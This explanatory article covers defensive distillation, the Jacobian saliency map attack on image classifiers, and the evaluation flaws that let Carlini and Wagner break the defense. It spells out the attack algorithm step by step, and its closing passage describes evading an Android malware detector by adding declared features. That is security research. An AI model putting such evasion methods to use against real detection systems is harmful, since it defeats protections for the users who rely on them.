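# The saliency map attack and the failure of defensive distillation

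## What was defensive distillation meant to protect against?

Defensive distillation is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to an input are less likely to change the network's answer. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for image classifiers and reported that it cut the success rate of one attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. That attack, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), uses a network's derivatives to pick a few pixels and then changes them by a large amount. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had fooled the defended networks on every image they tried (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016).

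### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function through many layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, the weights, come from training on correctly labeled images. The last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax then turns the logits, Z, into probabilities, F, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. The network labels the image with the most probable class.

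A training algorithm uses derivatives to compute how a small change in each weight would change the error on the training images, then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, use derivatives to compute how the output changes with each pixel, and nudge the pixels. Most attacks on image classifiers from this period use some version of this method.

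The experiments on defensive distillation use two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and the task is to name the digit. Each image is 28 pixels square, so the input is 784 numbers between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image is 32 pixels square, with three color values per pixel.

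### The attacker

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that a person looking at the image often does not notice the alteration. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced JSMA, recounts an early case in which small changes to a picture of a vehicle led a network to label it an ostrich. The practical worries included a driverless car misreading a stop sign, or a bank's software reading the digits on a check as a larger amount. These attacks happen after training and change only the input.

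In the JSMA paper, Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers by their goals and their knowledge. The weakest goal is to make a network less confident, and the strongest is to make it assign a particular image to a particular wrong class. An attack that aims for a wrong label chosen in advance is called a targeted attack, and they later tested defensive distillation against attacks of this kind. On a ten-class dataset, each image has nine possible wrong labels. The attacker with the most knowledge has the training data and the whole network, while the one with the least has only a collection of inputs with their outputs. JSMA is near the top of this scale because it is a white-box attack, which means that the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, though not necessarily its training data.

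Papernot and colleagues intended defensive distillation to withstand even an attacker who could read every weight in the network. They reasoned that keeping the network secret would add little protection, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. An attacker without access to the real network could train a substitute and attack that instead.

The alteration needs a limit, or the attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 1. Researchers measure the size of the change in three main ways. L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, by any amount. L2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

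The choice of measure matters a good deal. Suppose an attacker turns 16 black pixels of an MNIST image fully white. The L0 distance is 16, the L2 distance is 4 and the L-infinity distance is 1. Now suppose the attacker instead brightens all 784 pixels by 0.1. The L0 distance jumps to 784, while the L2 distance is only 2.8 and the L-infinity distance 0.1. Which of the two is the "smaller" change depends entirely on the ruler, and Carlini and Wagner note that none of the rulers matches human perception perfectly. The original evaluation of defensive distillation used L0. (Color images add a wrinkle. JSMA counts each color value of a pixel as a separate feature, whereas Carlini and Wagner prefer to count a pixel once if any of its three values changes.)

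Defensive distillation was meant to increase a network's robustness, which Papernot and colleagues defined as the size of the smallest change that alters the network's label for an image, averaged over the images it would normally receive. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust by this definition but useless, so they added conditions. A defense should preserve accuracy, require little or no change to the architecture and not slow the network down in use. It should also work against altered images some distance from the training images, not only against infinitesimal changes.

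### Distillation as a way to shrink networks

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to make networks smaller, not to defend them against attackers. They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. A very large network, or an average of several networks, tends to be accurate but needs too much computation to serve large numbers of users. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate the large one.

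The small network imitates the large network's probabilities. An ordinary training label, or hard label, names only the correct class. A trained network gives some probability to every class, and even the tiny probabilities carry information. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Class probabilities used as training targets are called soft labels.

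Numbers that close to zero have almost no influence on training, though. Hinton and colleagues made them larger by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

An ordinary softmax has T = 1. To see what other values do, suppose a network given an untidy 7 computes logits of 5 for "7", 3 for "1" and 0 for "4", with the other digits ignored.

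| Temperature | Probability of "7" | Probability of "1" | Probability of "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 32.9% | 18.0% |
| 20 | 37.3% | 33.7% | 29.0% |
| 100 | 34.1% | 33.4% | 32.4% |

A high temperature makes the class probabilities more equal, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely class. The order of the classes stays the same, so changing the temperature of a trained network changes its apparent confidence but not the label it predicts.

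In Hinton and colleagues' procedure, the large network produces soft labels at a high temperature, and the small network trains on them at the same temperature but is used at temperature 1. On the MNIST test set, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single constant, the network's bias against the class "3", it labeled 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the soft labels on other digits.

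### The defensive version

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels and dropped the shrinking. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images with these soft labels, again at temperature T. This is the distilled network.
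4. Deploy the distilled network at temperature 1.

The teacher is not needed after the second step. The first step differs slightly from the method of Hinton and colleagues, who raised the temperature of a network that had already finished training, whereas here the teacher trains at the high temperature from the start. Papernot and colleagues tried temperatures up to 100. The method adds one round of training, and the deployed network has the same size and speed as an undefended one, which is a large part of why the method looked attractive.

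### Why its authors expected it to help

One reason was overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training images so tightly that it does badly on others. With a hard label, the training error on an image is $-\log F_t$, where $F_t$ is the probability of the correct class. The only way to lower it is to push that probability toward 1 and all the rest toward 0, even for a 7 so badly written that it could pass for a 1. With soft labels the error becomes

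$$-\sum_i F_i \log F_i^d$$

where $F_i$ is the teacher's probability for class i and $F_i^d$ is the distilled network's. If the teacher gives the messy digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the distilled network does best by matching those figures. Papernot and colleagues expected this to stop the network from making overconfident predictions, and so to improve its behavior on inputs a little way off from the training images.

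Papernot and colleagues also expected distillation to produce a smoother function. If the output changes steeply with the pixels, a small alteration to the image can change the output a lot, so a defender wants a gentler slope. For any given logits, a higher temperature reduces the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. The deployed network runs at temperature 1, where that reduction no longer applies directly. But they supposed that training at a high temperature would build the lower sensitivity into the weights, so that changing the temperature later could not undo it. They presented this as an intuition that fitted their experiments and left the formal analysis to future work.

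The argument has a more awkward gap concerning the soft labels. The error above is smallest when the distilled network reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would just reproduce the teacher. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this and attributed the benefit to the imperfections of real training, which uses a finite number of images and rarely finds the true optimum. That is possible, but they did not show why these imperfections should favor robustness. They also appealed to a theorem from learning theory about when a training method generalizes, meaning that its results carry over to fresh inputs from the same source as the training data. But, as they noted elsewhere in the paper, adversarial examples need not come from that source. They offered the analysis as a first step, said they had not strictly proved even the claim about generalization, and relied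 mainly on experiments to support the defense.

Whether less overfitting should help depends on why adversarial examples exist. Carlini and Wagner described two explanations. The older one is that a network is a highly irregular function with "blind spots" between its training images, which soft labels might smooth away. The other is that networks behave almost linearly around any given image, so many small changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Carlini and Wagner thought the evidence favored the second explanation, which gives much less reason to expect distillation to help.

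### The papers in order

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Somesh Jha and Ananthram Swami worked on both the attack and the defense. Matt Fredrikson and Berkay Celik joined them for the attack, and Xi Wu joined them for the defense.

- November 2015: Papernot and colleagues posted the paper on JSMA, and in the same month the Papernot and colleagues paper on defensive distillation appeared.
- May 2016: Papernot and colleagues presented the defense at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.
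- July 2016: Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, circulated a short first paper that broke the defense with a modified JSMA. Days later Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distilled networks also resisted the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount.
- August 2016: Carlini and Wagner posted their longer paper, with three new attacks, one for each distance measure. Carlini and Wagner presented it at the same IEEE symposium in May 2017.
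- May 2017: Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could now evade the original defense. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs.

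## How does the saliency map attack choose its pixels?

JSMA changes an image two pixels at a time. At each step it uses the network's derivatives to estimate which two pixels would do most to move the label toward the attacker's target, turns both fully white, and computes the label again. Papernot and colleagues wanted the smallest change that produces the target label, but neural networks are too irregular for an attacker to find it exactly, so they used this rule of thumb.

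### The table of derivatives

The attack begins with one derivative for every combination of pixel and class. For a network with M pixels $x_i$ and N outputs $F_j$, the table is

$$\nabla F(X) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(X)}{\partial x_i}\right]_{i \in 1..M,\; j \in 1..N}$$

The attack uses the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its input pixels, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. For MNIST it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries. Each entry is the rate at which one class's output changes as one pixel gets brighter. An attacker who knows the weights can compute all the entries layer by layer with the chain rule.

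Papernot and colleagues illustrated the idea on a tiny two-input network trained to compute a logical AND. The output should be 1 only if both inputs round to 1. With the first input at 1, they raised the second from 0.37 to 0.43. Both values round to 0, so the output should have stayed at 0, but it jumped from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in that narrow band and close to zero when either input is near 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in the input will cause a large change in the output.

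### Scoring a single pixel

A saliency map gives every pixel a score. Researchers had already used such maps to visualize which parts of an image a network's answer depends on. The adversarial version scores each pixel by how much brightening it would help the target class t:

$$S(X,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

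The attack excludes any pixel that, when brightened, would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of all the other classes. It scores each remaining pixel by multiplying the sizes of these two effects. An attacker who wants to darken pixels instead reverses both conditions.

Nothing forces the score to be a product. Most attacks define a loss, a single number that the attacker tries to lower, and derive each step from it. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, point out that JSMA has no loss function and applies a heuristic directly to the Jacobian. (McDaniel, one of JSMA's inventors, is a co-author.)

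### Scoring pairs

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs, where one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. They also replaced the probabilities F with the logits Z in their experiments, which turns out to matter a good deal. For a pair of pixels p and q, the attack computes

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

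For each pair of pixels, α is the pair's effect on the target class and β is its total effect on all the other classes. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attack chooses the one with the largest −αβ.

Their own example shows why pairs help:

| | Effect on target | Effect on other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

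The single-pixel map excludes both pixels. The first would raise the target class strongly, but it would also raise the other classes by a trivial 0.1. The second would lower the other classes a lot, but it would also lower the target slightly. The pair is accepted because changing both pixels raises the target and lowers the other classes.

Searching pairs of pixels takes much longer than searching single pixels. An image of 784 pixels has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs. Scoring one pair takes only a few additions and a multiplication, so the search is manageable for MNIST, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 color values, has about 4.7 million pairs. ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 36 billion pairs per image at the size that Carlini and Wagner used. They could not run JSMA on it, and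 they found that its success rate fell dramatically without the pair search. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, still reported that the original method ran out of memory on ImageNet. Larger groups of pixels would make the two conditions even easier to meet, but the search would take longer still.

### The loop

The full attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
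2. Score every pair of available pixels and take the best one.
3. Add a fixed amount, θ, to both pixels.
4. Remove from the search any changed pixel that is now fully black or fully white.
5. Stop if the network gives the target label, if the attack has reached its limit on changes, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise go back to the first step.

Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1. Since brightness runs from 0 to 1, this turns every chosen pixel fully white and removes it from the rest of the search. With smaller or negative steps, the attack needed to change more pixels. A large step also adds no more to the L0 distance than a small one.

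The other parameter, Υ, is the largest percentage of pixels that the attack may change. At two pixels per step, the maximum number of steps is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

With Υ set to 14.5%, the limit is 56 steps (56.84 rounded down). Each step changes two pixels, so the attack can change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

The published procedure starts its search with every pixel, including those that are already white, so the attack could waste part of a step on a pixel that it cannot brighten. The version in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, leaves out white pixels from the start, so it searches fewer than 306,936 pairs for an image with any white pixels.

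### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early and well-studied network for reading digits. Their version labeled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network misread every image as each of the nine wrong digits, a total of 270,000 attempts.

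The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. A successful attempt changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784, and took less than a second. The average over all attempts was slightly higher, at 4.44%, because failed attempts changed as many pixels as the limit allowed. Success rates were almost identical on the training and test images, so the weakness also affected images the network had been trained on.

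Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, but it was very hard to turn other digits into a 1 or a 7. This seems natural because a 1 has few strokes, and the attack can only add white to a black background, not erase strokes.

Darkening pixels worked less well than brightening them. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts with θ = −1, although the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62% on average. Papernot and colleagues suggested that removing pixels leaves the network with less information to recognize any digit. The lower success rate may also be partly because most of an MNIST image is already black, so there is much less to darken than to brighten.

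People must also still recognize what an adversarial example originally showed. To check this, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of altered digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. Roughly 97% of the attack's attempts had succeeded within the 14.29% limit, so Papernot and colleagues concluded that the attack could fool the network while people still saw the original digit.

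Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, described the limit of 112 pixels as the threshold at which people could detect the change. But Papernot and colleagues chose 14.5% because larger allowances barely raised the success rate. The study of human perception also gives limited support for a precise threshold. It put every image with between 14.29% and 100% of its pixels changed into one group, so it cannot show where in that range recognition starts to fail. It also tested whether people could still read the digit, not whether they noticed the tampering, and a digit covered in white specks can be legible but obviously odd.

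### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues said they used logits because the softmax forces the outputs to sum to one, which produced "extreme derivative values" that made the saliency map less accurate. They reported better results with logits. But when they later attacked distilled networks, they used the probabilities, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately. Carlini and Wagner called the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F.

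The change looks like a technicality, but it alters what the attack does. Probabilities always sum to one, so when a pixel changes, the gains and losses across the classes must cancel out:

$$\sum_j F_j = 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sum_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding this up over the two pixels of a pair gives β = −α. The conditions α > 0 and β < 0 are then equivalent, and the score −αβ equals α². Since α must be positive, the pair with the largest α² also has the largest α. JSMA-F therefore picks the pair that raises the target probability fastest, and the other classes don't affect the choice.

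The pair search also becomes unnecessary. A pair's α is the sum of two separate derivatives, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives, which can be found by sorting 784 numbers instead of scoring 306,936 pairs. The example in the table above could not occur with probabilities, because the first pixel's effects, 5 and 0.1, do not sum to zero. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, write the single-pixel map with probabilities and call it too strict because the sum over the other classes so often rules a pixel out. That explanation works only for logits, because with probabilities the second condition never excludes a pixel that meets the first.

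Logits have no fixed sum, so in JSMA-Z the two conditions really are separate. Papernot and colleagues recognized this and gave it as the reason for imposing both. The trouble is that the logit conditions do not track the probability that the attacker wants to raise. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, make the difference visible by differentiating the logarithm of the target probability:

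$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Each rival class counts in proportion to its current probability, so a class with a probability of zero has no effect. JSMA-Z instead gives every rival class the same weight.

Suppose an image has a probability of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and almost zero for every other class, and the attacker's target is class 2. Combey and colleagues use these probabilities to show that JSMA-Z works to lower the logits of classes whose probabilities are already near zero. It can even accept a pixel that makes the target less likely. For example, a pixel might raise the target's logit at a rate of 1, raise class 1's at a rate of 3, lower class 4's at a rate of 10 and affect no others. By the logit rules, α is 1 and β is 3 − 10 = −7, so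 the pixel passes with a score of 7 because of the large drop in class 4. But by the formula above, the logarithm of the target probability changes at a rate of 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.99.

JSMA-Z can also reject a pixel that would help the attack. A pixel that raises the target's logit by 2 and every other logit by 1 makes the target more probable, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. JSMA-Z still rejects this pixel because β is positive.

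All this suggests that JSMA-F should be the better attack on an ordinary network. The measurements are less tidy. The table gives the average number of changes on networks without a working defense, with no cap on the number of pixels:

| Test | JSMA-Z, MNIST | JSMA-F, MNIST | JSMA-Z, CIFAR-10 | JSMA-F, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, random target | 56 | 45 | 58 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner, easiest target | 20 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
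| Wiyatno and Xu, easiest target | 52.0 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Both versions succeeded every time in these tests. On MNIST, JSMA-F needed fewer changes in both papers. On CIFAR-10 the papers disagree about which version is better, and by a wide margin. The reason is unclear. (A warning for anyone who reads both: Wiyatno and Xu use a plus or minus sign in the name to show whether the attack brightens or darkens, so their "JSMA-Z" is the logit version that darkens pixels.)

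The extreme derivatives that worried Papernot and colleagues do occur. The derivative of the target probability is $F_t$ times the derivative of its logarithm, so if the target starts with a probability of one in a million, that factor makes every derivative a million times smaller. Because the factor is the same for every pixel, it doesn't change their ranking, provided that the computer can still represent numbers that small.

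### Why the change need not be the smallest

JSMA is a greedy search, so at each step it picks the pixels that look best at that moment. It never undoes a change, so a pixel that has turned white stays white even if later changes make it unnecessary. Papernot and colleagues described the method as a heuristic search without backtracking, and Carlini and Wagner noted that it "makes no claims of optimality".

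A greedy search can change more pixels than necessary. Suppose the target's logit has to gain 12 points on its strongest rival. Whitening pixel pair A would gain 6 points, and whitening pair B or C alone would gain 5, but B and C reinforce each other and would gain 12 together. The search takes A first because it is the best single step. It is then still 6 points short and needs both B and C, so it changes six pixels when four would have been enough.

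A greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for the same number of items if adding an item never reduces the total and each item adds less the more items have already been chosen. The second condition is called submodularity. Pairs B and C violate it, because each is worth more once the other is in place. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) shows by counterexample that submodularity also fails for the objective of a different attack on image classifiers. For that attack, a search that could also remove earlier choices did slightly better than a purely greedy one.

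JSMA's scores are rough even for a single step. A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but the attack moves a pixel all the way to white, and the derivative may change considerably along the way. The score also ignores how much the pixel can still brighten. A pixel at 0.9 can brighten by only 0.1, yet JSMA treats it like a black pixel with the same derivatives. Combey and colleagues built one variant that weights the rival classes by their probabilities and another that also multiplies each derivative by the remaining distance to white. Both needed fewer changes than the original on average, so the original had missed some smaller sets of changes. Carlini and Wagner's later L0 attack found even smaller sets.

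Wiyatno and Xu found evidence that greedy search is part of the problem. They built a more flexible version of JSMA-F that can choose at every step whether to brighten or darken pixels and which wrong label to target. It can make any sequence of changes that the ordinary brightening attack can, so a perfect search would never do worse with the extra options. On MNIST the flexible attack needed fewer changes, averaging 14.1 against 17.9 for the ordinary attack on its easiest target, but on CIFAR-10 it needed more, 19.1 against 15.5.

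## What did the original evaluation measure and find?

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against JSMA on two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Both had nine layers: four convolutional layers that detect small local patterns, two pooling layers that shrink the result, two fully connected layers and the softmax. The CIFAR-10 network was wider because its images contain more data. Without any defense, the MNIST network labeled 99.51% of its test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network labeled 80.95% correctly.

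For each network, the researchers attacked 100 random test images nine times each, once for every wrong label, for a total of 900 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the network gave the target label before the attack had changed more than 112 features. They justified this limit, which is 14.29% of an MNIST image, with their earlier study of people reading altered digits. The same limit is only 3.6% of the color values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the earlier study did not test photographs.

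Two technical choices in the evaluation became important later. It used JSMA-F, the version of the attack that uses probabilities, and its software did arithmetic in 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which graphics cards process quickly. Float32 cannot represent positive numbers much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so they become zero.

### Success rates

The table shows what percentage of the 900 attempts succeeded. The temperature is the one used in training, because every network ran at temperature 1 during the attack.

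| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 2 | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On MNIST, the number of successful attempts fell from 863 to 4. This drop is far too large to be chance, even though the nine attempts on each image start from the same picture and so are not independent. The attack succeeded 4 times at T = 40, 13 times at T = 50 and 4 times at T = 100, but these differences are too small to show which temperature is best.

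(The CIFAR-10 figures vary a little within the paper. It also gives the undefended success rate as 89.9% and 92.78%, and the rate at T = 20 as 16.76%. The discrepancies don't affect the conclusion.)

Above a certain temperature the curve flattens, at about 0% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the soft labels were almost uniform by then, so a higher temperature could not make them more uniform. In support, they reported that the CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, where 0.10 would be perfectly uniform. This explanation works only if the logits stay about the same size when the training temperature rises, and Carlini and Wagner later found that they grow enormously.

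### Soft labels or temperature?

Nearly all of defensive distillation's benefit came from raising the temperature. Distillation at T = 1 still trains the second network on the first one's probabilities, but the attack's success rate fell by only about five percentage points on MNIST and rose by about the same amount on CIFAR-10.

This is compatible with the theory behind the defense, since soft labels carry little extra information at T = 1. But it is equally compatible with the temperature affecting the finished network in some other way, unrelated to the information in the labels.

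In one experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained the MNIST network with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1 and the target for each wrong class to 0.01 instead of 0. Every 7 therefore gets the same label, whether or not it looks like a 1. JSMA still succeeded in 86% of attempts on this network, compared with less than 1% on the distilled network. They concluded that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes explained the difference.

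The comparison doesn't establish that the more informative labels made the distilled network resistant, because that network had also trained at a high temperature, unlike the smoothed one. The result for label smoothing, 86%, is close to the 91% for distillation at T = 1, as one would expect if the high temperature caused the resistance. A cleaner test would be to attack the teacher, which trains on hard labels at a high temperature, after setting its temperature back to 1. If the teacher resisted JSMA as well as the distilled network did, the soft labels would be irrelevant.

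David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow had independently found a conflicting result, that label smoothing gave partial protection against the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing might be enough to stop an attack that takes little computation, but not a more powerful iterative one like JSMA. In making this reasonable suggestion, they conceded that a defense can look good or bad depending on which attack the tester picks.

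### Accuracy and confidence

The defense had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the distilled MNIST network labeled 99.05% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.51% for the undefended one, and the CIFAR-10 network improved slightly, from 80.95% to 81.39%. The largest loss at any temperature was under 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 1.37 on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the MNIST network, its accuracy was 99.4% without distillation and 99.1% with it at T = 100.

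On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 0.46 percentage points at T = 20, but this nearly doubled the error rate, from 49 errors in 10,000 images to 95. Most defenders would still accept that in exchange for near-immunity to attack.

Papernot and colleagues also measured confidence on CIFAR-10. They took the probability that the network gave to its chosen class, counted it as zero whenever the choice was wrong, and averaged over the test images. This average rose from 71.85% for distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20, which they presented as a further advantage.

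The average counts wrong answers as zero, so it cannot exceed the network's accuracy, which was 81.39% at T = 20. Dividing the average by the accuracy shows that the distilled network gave its correct labels an average probability of 99.6%. The equivalent figure at T = 1 is roughly 89%, assuming that accuracy there was close to the undefended network's. Papernot and colleagues had expected soft labels to prevent overconfidence, but in use the distilled network gave nearly all its correct labels a probability close to 1.

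### The robustness figure

A success rate depends on the limit of 112 features, so Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness, the average smallest change that alters the label. They could not search every possible change, so they used the ones that JSMA found:

$$\rho(F) \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{X \in \mathcal{X}} \min_{t} \, n(X,t)$$

Here $n(X,t)$ is the percentage of features that JSMA changed to move image $X$ to target class $t$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the full test set of 10,000 images. For each image, the formula takes the smallest $n(X,t)$ among the nine targets.

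| | Undefended | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (T = 20) | 1.55%, about 12 pixels | 13.79%, about 108 pixels | 790% |
| CIFAR-10 (T = 50) | 0.39%, about 12 color values | 2.56%, about 79 color values | 556% |

If these were true minimum changes, they would be impressive. The trouble is that an attack can only give an upper limit. When JSMA fools a network by changing 100 pixels, it proves that 100 pixels are enough. It doesn't prove that 99 are too few, or even that 5 are. Write $d(X)$ for the true smallest change and $d_A(X)$ for the smallest one that attack A finds. Then

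$$d_A(X) = d(X) + g_A(X), \qquad g_A(X) \geq 0$$

where $g_A(X)$ is the amount by which the attack misses the best solution. A defense can raise the left-hand side by raising $d$, which is real robustness, or by raising $g_A$, which only means that this attack now performs worse. The figures of 1.55% and 13.79% can't distinguish between the two. They are compatible with a distilled network that is exactly as fragile as the undefended one, or more so.

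*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, May 2016) compared two ways of finding adversarial examples for a LeNet digit classifier, an older optimization attack and a new method based on linear programming. The older attack found adversarial examples that changed no pixel by more than 20 out of 255 brightness levels for 1.32% of the test images, and the new method found them for 7.15%.

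They then tried to strengthen the network by training it further on adversarial examples from the older attack. The share of vulnerable images fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with that attack, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the better method. The network had learned to resist little beyond the older attack's examples. Defensive distillation differs in that it never trains on JSMA's output, but Bastani and colleagues' warning applies to any evaluation that relies on a single attack.

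Failed attempts are a further problem because they don't provide even an upper limit. At T = 20 on MNIST, only 12 of the 900 attempts succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images had no successful attempt. In the JSMA paper, Papernot and colleagues counted a failed attempt as if it had used the maximum number of changes allowed. If they did so again here, most images entered the average at about 14.29%, and the reported 13.79% largely reflects the maximum they chose.

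### A second attack and a second kind of data

In July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel tested the defense against the fast gradient sign method. This attack shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the training error L:

$$X' = X + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_X L\right)$$

"On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation", a short report by Papernot and McDaniel, tested the defense against the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step. The attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. It succeeded against 88.03% of the 10,000 MNIST test images on an undefended network, and against fewer than 1.5% on a network distilled at temperature T = 100. The report does not mention Carlini and Wagner's first paper.

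The second attack added much less evidence than how different it looks from the first would suggest, even though it was tested on 10,000 images rather than 100. Both attacks get their directions from derivatives that pass through the softmax, so anything that ruined those derivatives would stop both. If a derivative rounds to zero, its sign is also zero, and the pixel doesn't change.

The method can also be weak on networks with no defense. Bastani and colleagues tried it on LeNet with a shift of 20 brightness levels, and it found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images. Their own method found hundreds within the same distance. Papernot and McDaniel's baseline was still fair, because the attack clearly works on an ordinary network at ε = 0.3, a shift almost four times as large. But a low success rate from this attack is weak evidence that a network has no adversarial examples.

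Results outside image classification were weaker. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) applied distillation to networks that detect malicious Android apps. Each input was a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to use the camera. The attack was a simplified JSMA that added one feature at a time, always the one with the largest derivative toward the label "harmless". To keep the malware working, it only added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions and components, and it could add at most 20.

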